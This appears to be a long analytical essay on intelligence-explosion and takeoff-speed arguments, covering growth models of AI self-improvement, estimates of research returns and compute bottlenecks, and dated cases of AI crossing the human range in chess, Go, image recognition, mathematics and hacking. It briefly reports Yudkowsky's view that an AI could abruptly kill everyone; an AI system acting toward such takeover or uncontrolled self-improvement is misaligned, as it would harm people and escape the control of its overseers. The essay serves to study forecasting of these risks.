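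Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A program might read a whole library, run on more computers, or need only one missing insight. He also described a two-part system that performs only as well as its better part. The weaker part could improve for years without visible effect, then suddenly overtake the other and determine the system's performance. A comment in *Superintelligence 6*, from the online reading group on the book, fairly criticises two of his three arguments about algorithms. They explain how people might mistake easy progress for hard progress, but give no reason to think progress will be easy. The fraction, optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is a good way of organising the question, but it doesn't supply a value for either quantity.

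According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Vinge's hard takeoff of under a hundred hours would be fast. Thorstad reports that Bostrom considered a moderate or fast takeoff highly likely, which is a strong claim given that it depends on two unknown quantities.

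### The case against a runaway

In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years. He doubted only that they would improve themselves at a runaway pace, and thought that people might have to program much of the superhuman ability themselves, "painfully".

He quotes Bostrom's 2002 prediction that the period in which machines and people are roughly matched "will likely be brief", and asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we thought. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that an explosion would start exactly at our level. But if our level isn't special, there is also no reason to expect machines to stay there for long, so the objection doesn't count against Bostrom's prediction.

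Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that doing a task well is different from getting better at improving. By 2016 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, rather than the speech recognition systems, had improved deep learning itself. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better learners, and average IQ rose only slowly over the twentieth century. The argument works against the idea that any clever program will automatically improve itself. It doesn't apply to a program whose skill is AI research, and Walsh gave no reason to think such a program was impossible.

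He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Allen's co-author. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, each further step requires more specialised knowledge. So even a machine that improved exponentially might make slow progress if the problems grew harder even faster.

Computational complexity also sets limits. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more items. Other problems can't be solved by any computer at any speed. The usual reply, which Walsh partly accepts, is that practical AI uses approximate methods. A superintelligence also only has to outperform people, who face the same limits, and it can do so within those limits.

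Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but thinks it should be uncontroversial that they won't then improve explosively through many orders of magnitude. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so claims that it will happen need extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, had been growing faster than exponentially when a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

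The claim seems more or less extraordinary depending on which history one considers. Hutter repeats Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. By those estimates, growth has accelerated greatly before. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an online essay, reports that a model of such acceleration may no longer predict an explosion if one estimates one of its key numbers from more recent data.

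Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the ones that are hard to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the researcher. That is convincing, but it settles only half of Bostrom's fraction. AI could also multiply the number of researchers, and discoveries would come faster only if research effort grew faster than the difficulty.

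Bottlenecks could also limit self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This is a powerful argument against growth without limit, but a tenfold speed-up would still turn ten years of research into one, which is enough to make the period when AI is at the human level brief. Much depends on how large the slow part is and whether machines can find a way around it.

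Hardware also faces physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best circuits already use transistors only about ten atoms wide, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Shrinking transistors further may improve chips only a little, though this wouldn't limit improvements in software.

His last argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

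For chess and Go, the straight line is partly a result of the Elo scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to offer a better measure. Until somebody does, his evidence makes it hard to believe that more hardware alone would cause an explosion. The evidence has less bearing on Vinge's "only briefly", because a chess program that gains rating points at a steady rate will still pass the world champion. The time it takes to go from an ordinary player's level to the champion's depends on the number of points between them.

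### Gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a new argument for the gradual view. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He argued that this earlier AI will already transform the world, and that a superintelligence will therefore enter an economy that other AI systems have been speeding up for years.

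He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

An exchange on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online post, includes a simple way to apply the test. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If people produce a constant 100, the result depends on how fast AI's output grows:

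| | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| Total four years before the first one-year doubling | 101 | 100 |
| Total when that doubling begins | 200 | 112.5 |
| Total one year later | 400 | 225 |
| Result | Slow | Fast |

In the tripling case, total output almost doubles in the four years beforehand, and a little ordinary growth in what people produce completes the doubling. In the tenfold case, it rises by only an eighth. The dividing line is growth of about threefold a year. Under these assumptions, a dispute that had often relied on analogies therefore depends on a rate that economists could observe.

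There is some historical support for gradual change. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such jump between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

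Yudkowsky argued with Christiano at length in 2021. He granted that a slightly worse version nearly always comes first, but said that it might come only just before. His example was Fermi's nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet produced hardly any power. He also argued that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but not a tenth of our technology. Christiano had answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still shows that a fairly small change in a brain can open up a great many skills at once.

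Christiano's point about incentives is a good reason to expect useful AI before superintelligence, and AI has since become useful without becoming superintelligent. His point doesn't determine how many years will separate the two. Yudkowsky's examples show that sudden jumps are possible, but not that AI will make one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would give any warning, because laws and bureaucracy can keep a capable system out of building, medicine and transport. He expected the economy to go on growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

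A slow takeoff doesn't count against Vinge either. In the tripling case, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. Some of that growth would come from running more copies, so it isn't a direct measure of ability. But this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, and most people would still call five years brief.

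## Mathematical models of the feedback loop, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2023, economists and forecasters have tried to calculate what Yudkowsky had asked about, how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Most of them adapted an equation for how research drives economic growth, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, by replacing the researchers with AI systems.

### The standard model

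Let A stand for the quality of AI software. It is easiest to think of A as efficiency, so that when A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI systems of the same ability on the same computers. The equation gives the growth rate of A, which is the percentage by which it rises each month:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.
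- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as the software improves.
- c is a constant that sets the pace at the start.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows the same researchers down by 24%, because they have already found the easier ideas. Progress at a company with a fixed number of researchers would therefore keep slowing.

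Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more hardware. When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, so R is proportional to A and the equation shrinks to:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

People usually compare λ and β by their ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling in quality comes faster than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky's k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, had the same threshold of 1.

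### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 6 months and λ is 0.6. With β at 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. With β at 0.6, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 6 months. With β at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

| Doublings of A | Total improvement | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
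|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 16 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 43 months | 120 months | 605 months |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 46 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), using the unrounded value of 0.87). No real process can do this. By the 101st doubling, the AI would have about 15 seconds to think of an improvement, test it and install it. A program also needs some computation to do anything useful, so a fixed set of computers can never run infinitely many researchers.

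In the top row, which is the most relevant to Vinge's "only briefly", AI crosses a human range three doublings wide in 16 months with r at 1.5 and in 21 months with r at 0.75, so an explosion again makes little difference to the time AI spends at human level. This assumes that ability rises as fast as A, which is doubtful, because having a thousand times as many researchers is not equivalent to making one researcher a thousand times as clever. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

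The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used an average λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the standard assumption is that it less than doubles the rate because researchers get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

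### Davidson's model and Forethought's

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published one of the first detailed models of a takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, spending on chips, chip quality and software quality all grew together, and AI gradually sped up research as it took over more tasks. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to when it could do all of it, and his central estimate was about three years. The predicted dates also depended on a guess at how much computing it would take to train an AI that could do all of this work.

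By 2025 Davidson had joined Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, which he wrote with Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, improves chip designs, or helps build more chips. The software loop can run fastest because it doesn't require new chip factories, so in most recent models researchers hold hardware fixed and study whether better software alone could sustain an explosion.

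In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, and put r between 1 and 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far such an explosion would go. They ran their model many times with randomly chosen values, using a central r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

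They also needed a ceiling, the best that software could ever do on a given set of computers. If the ceiling is a thousand times better than the starting point, the explosion in the worked example ends after ten doublings, a little under three years in. To set the ceiling, they asked various people how far software might go beyond the efficiency of the human brain. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, one author agreed that it should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the lower end of the range would also make an early stop more likely.

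### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past. If software has improved at a steady rate for years, the extra researchers must have just made up for the harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that:

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

If a field's algorithms double in efficiency every year while its researchers double in number every two years, r is 2.

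*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead used the number of staff at leading AI companies. It also used a different measure of software quality, the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r just above 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an earlier estimate in 2024 using computer chess.

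| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1, though they are not all of the same statistical kind. That range depends on a count of papers about language, but much of the progress in language models began in other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses shortcuts between layers that researchers developed for image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for language models from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing since late 2022. The result was about 0.96, roughly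 half their estimate from papers.

The errors could make the estimate of r too low or too high. Universities contribute ideas too, and their research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' has, so including it would raise r. But computing power grew very quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to better software may have required the additional hardware. The Transformer, for example, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware than the historical record suggests.

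All the estimates also assume steady progress, because good year-by-year measurements of software quality don't exist. Data this poor show only that r is probably somewhere near 1, where a small error in the estimate can change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse.

### More workers and more capable workers

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

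He therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of work that AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing). An explosion requires the returns to exceed 1 for both. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people become the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the company just spreads the same computers over more tasks.

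Tadepalli measured capability by the time horizon, a statistic from the AI evaluation organisation METR that gives the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculated from the variation in length of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people are doing 40% of the research, one doubling cuts that to 16% and another to about 6%.

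On these figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the share depends on the ranges he chose. A more solid result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The capability figure is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that real research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, and that length is what makes a task hard for AI.

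### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Tadepalli leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Researchers usually have to test new training methods, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers to do so.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages double compared with the price of computing and σ is 2.58, the company uses about six times as much computing per researcher. If σ is 0, the mix stays the same, because an extra researcher adds nothing without the usual number of experiments.

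*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case implies. If σ is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for the missing experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

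Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper compared with researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, which gives a σ of 2.58 and supports an explosion. But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to a company's largest models, and each of those has become much more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, σ came out at about zero, which would rule out an explosion.

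The data can't settle which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how computing was split between research and training at only one company in one year, so they assumed every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

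Even with a σ below 1, software progress can speed up a lot before it reaches the cap. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, meaning that thinking can replace experiments fairly well. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about twelve days. The cap falls steeply as σ falls. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, unlimited researchers could only double the pace when σ is 0.5.

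Ho and Whitfill calculated r for the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. They estimated that about two-thirds of companies' spending on AI research goes to computing. Doubling the researchers without adding computers would then raise research effort by only about 26%, and r would fall to a third of its earlier value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates are also below 1.

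A good reply to this is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many researchers. Both inputs then grow together and the original r applies. The reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the company's best model, the efficiency gains go into making each experiment bigger.

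So a lot depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If a trial run at a thousandth of full size is enough, a company can do a thousand trials for the price of one full-sized run. That helps it once, but to keep accelerating it would need to learn from smaller and smaller trials. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and call the evidence on computing mixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much the budget affects what they discover.

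### A million researchers at once

Even with unlimited computing power, dividing up the work would still be a problem. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. In the standard equation with λ at 0.6, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would immediately make progress about 250 times as fast.

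Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues against extending the equation that far. A robot factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, because many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but don't make any one of them finish sooner.

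Trammell therefore adds another quantity, the technology for dividing up work and combining the results, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower too. If it improves slowly enough, the growth rate stops rising and progress settles into faster exponential growth. An r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion in his model, but no longer sufficient.

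Almost nobody has measured how quickly the technology for dividing up work improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and finding the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He also expects a large one-off gain when AI agents take over research from people, since the agents can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly.

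### Ord's generation time

In the standard equation, self-improvement is also continuous, as if AI researchers became slightly better every second. Ord showed in August 2026 that this assumption is much of the reason reaching infinity seems easy.

He began with a more general equation, in which the speed at which A rises can depend on A in any way. If f(A) is that speed, the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is:

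t* = ∫ dA / f(A), added up from A₀ to infinity

The time each small step upwards takes is its size divided by the speed of growth at that point, and the integral adds up these times. Growth is singular if and only if the total time is finite.

| Speed at which A rises | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linearly | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A × log A | Double exponentially | No |
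| A^1.001 | Towards a vertical line | Yes |
| A² | Towards a vertical line | Yes |

The standard model contains only powers of A, so any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite within a finite time. The third row shows that this results from using only powers. Double exponential growth, as in 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, is far faster than exponential, yet A is finite on every date. Such growth could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' findings, in proportion to log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

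Growth that is extremely fast but always finite is a narrow exception in the continuous model. It becomes the normal case when self-improvement happens in rounds, with each AI system building the next. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. In the continuous model, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If AI instead completes one round a year and adds A² each time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. A remains finite after any number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

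Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time. This makes the generation time, the time one full round takes, the crucial quantity. Ord proved that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added up over infinitely many rounds, come to a finite total.
- The gains, added up over the same rounds, have no upper limit.

A generation time that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly for A to become infinite in a finite time. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass the ten-year mark. A then stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each round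 adds only 1 to it.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. The time needed varies widely with the kind of improvement. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from better tools should soon run out if the model itself stays the same.

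### The worked example with a minimum generation time

Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs now take three months or more, so three months is a reasonable minimum to try. If each round doubles A in the same explosive case, where r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the rounds get shorter as before until they last three months, and then stay at that length.

| Doublings of A | No minimum | One-month minimum | Three-month minimum |
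|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 35 months | 35 months | 38 months |
| 20 | 43 months | 46 months | 68 months |
| 30 | 46 months | 56 months | 98 months |

If each generation takes at least three months, acceleration stops at the sixth doubling. A then grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, and never becomes infinite. But the first ten doublings take only about three months longer than they would without the minimum, and the first three, which could cover the whole human range, take no longer at all. A minimum generation time is therefore a strong objection to infinite growth but a weak one to Vinge's "only briefly". If later rounds more than doubled A, growth would be faster than exponential even with rounds of fixed length, though still finite.

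Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would begin at the exponential pace of human research and accelerate as AI takes over and shortens each round of improvement. It would then continue at a much faster exponential pace and finally level off, perhaps well short of the best possible intelligence. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

Progress can also appear to rise to infinity because of the measure chosen, as with Hutter's two scales for chess. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, even if it was still poor at learning new skills.

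The dangers of fast progress don't require singular growth, or even acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Three doublings that would have taken eighteen months in total would take about eight weeks.

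## How long machines stayed at human level in single tasks, 1997 to 2026

For some tasks, dated results show how long AI took to cross the human range, so no model is needed. Chess has the best results of this kind because both people and programs have had ratings for decades.

### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates computers overtaking humans at chess to later than 1997. Many people use 1997 because Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games that May, but one short match doesn't settle which player is stronger overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka had an Elo rating of 2902, while Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, had 2851. Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 came eight years later. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online analysis, puts the overtaking in 2005, so the end date of the human-level period is fairly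 secure.

The start date is less certain. AI Impacts counts 49 years from beginner to superhuman, starting in 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. That rating comes from a chart by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had objected to Vinge's word "singularity", and Moravec cites no source for it. Another unsourced chart has a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would also make the rise from beginner to superhuman about half a century long.

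Chess programs stayed at human level for so long partly because the range of human skill in chess is enormous. Time at human level is the width of that range divided by the rate of progress. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one in favor of the stronger player, so the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen at his best mean odds of about 160,000 to one, or seventeen doublings. Programs took about 2.8 years for each doubling.

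There is no sign that chess programs stopped improving when they reached the human level, or improved much faster after passing it. The top program's rating rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, when it was 3558. Based on ratings, that program would score 98% against Carlsen at his peak, though the comparison is rough because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs.

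### Go, and the choice of starting point

Programs took at least thirty years to go from beating human beginners at Go to matching the top human players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The date is an informed guess, because early programs didn't play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. By October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win even one game in nine against Ke Jie, the October version was probably at least his equal.

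Go programs were in the lower part of the human range for most of the thirty years. By 2011 the program Zen had reached amateur 5 dan, a rank above the vast majority of hobbyists, and in October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui. In chess, the best program on the Swedish rating list had 1631 points in 1984, slightly more than an average player's 1500. If ratings rose evenly from then until 2006, programs reached professional level, about 2200, around 1994.

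| Starting point | Time to pass the best human at chess | Time to pass the best human at Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 49 years (from 1957) | 30 years or more (from 1987 or earlier) |
| Amateur | 22 years (from 1984) | 6 years (from 2011) |
| Professional | about 12 years (from about 1994) | 19 months (from October 2015) |
| First match win over a great champion | 9 years (from 1997) | 14 months (from March 2016) |

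Go can be read as supporting Vinge's remark if "humans" means professionals, and as refuting it if the word means beginners. The lower rows are probably the fairer test, because a beginner may be a very intelligent adult who learned the rules last week, and much of the distance from there to Ke Jie is practice. If everyone had trained as hard as he did, the human range would be far narrower and AI would have crossed it in fewer years.

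AlphaGo's neural networks were a real advance, but some of its apparent leap over earlier Go programs came from a much bigger and more expensive computer. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which collects results against rated humans, warns that the programs ran on very different hardware. At one event in November 2014 they used two-core laptops, and eleven months later AlphaGo used 1,202 processors.

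The war game StarCraft falls between Go and more recent tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that computer players took about 21 years to go from beginner level, when the game came out in 1998, to a high professional level. The first computer opponents could see things that human players couldn't, so dating beginner level to 1998 overstates their skill.

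### Image recognition

AI crossed the human range much faster at naming what is in a photograph. The usual test is ImageNet, which gives a program five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least a quarter of the pictures wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs reached the level of an untrained person at about that time, after more than 14 years of work, and matched a trained person only three years later.

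However, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives results for only two trained people, who first had to learn a large share of the categories. One got 5.1% of pictures wrong and the other 12.0%. On the pictures the weaker annotator labelled, GoogLeNet, the winning program in 2014, made 15 mistakes and the annotator made 31, but GoogLeNet had not caught up with the stronger annotator. On a smaller set that both people labelled, they both got only 2.4% of the pictures wrong, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. So whether GoogLeNet had reached human level depended on whether it was compared with the weaker annotator, the stronger one, or the two combined.

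The date when AI reached the level of the best human also depends on the measure used. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared newer programs with the best human labeller from an earlier study, and accepted any label that correctly described the picture. One program got 97.8% right and the human 97.4%. The program led because it did better on animals and plants; few people can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart. On everyday objects the human was still ahead, by 99.0% to 98.1%. AI therefore took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of the best human by one count, and more than ten by another.

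### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best school pupils in each country. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which is gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). There is no ordinary human score for comparison, but most adults would get close to zero, so AI presumably passed the ordinary person with its first few points. A gold-medal score can still be below the best human scores, because a few contestants get full marks in most years.

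In June 2026 the best AI model got six or seven out of ten research-level problems right in a test called First Proof (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). That September, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In October OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians understood the ideas (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). If the September solution holds up, AI took about fourteen months to go from winning a gold medal in a school contest to solving a problem that no mathematician had solved.

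That is very fast, but it is hard to convert into a length of time at human level. When AI solves an open problem, it does something the best mathematicians had not done. It might still be worse than they are at choosing which questions to ask, and people settle open questions all the time too. A fair comparison would give people and AI the same list of problems and the same few months. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a new test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consisting of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The human score was zero on the first day by design, so the test can measure how far AI gets beyond existing mathematics, but not when it passed the average mathematician.

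### FrontierMath and the forecasts

Epoch AI's older test, FrontierMath, has hard problems with known answers. The best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. In August 2025 he had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most. He had expected a similar rise to take three or four years, but it took about nine months.

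Part of the surprise comes from the way people read percentages. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A model that doubles its low score every few months seems to make little progress for a long time and then to master the test suddenly. FrontierMath scores are also based on an answer key, and no mathematician works in every field the test covers, so there is no obvious percentage at which AI became as good as an ordinary mathematician or better than the best.

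Todd reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year before that.

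These misses suggest that people have recently greatly overestimated how long AI needs to get from one level to the next. But predictions of rapid progress have also failed. Of the five well-known predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026, four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, but Todd also found that company leaders tended to predict advances too early. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

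### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has seen similarly fast progress in hacking. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

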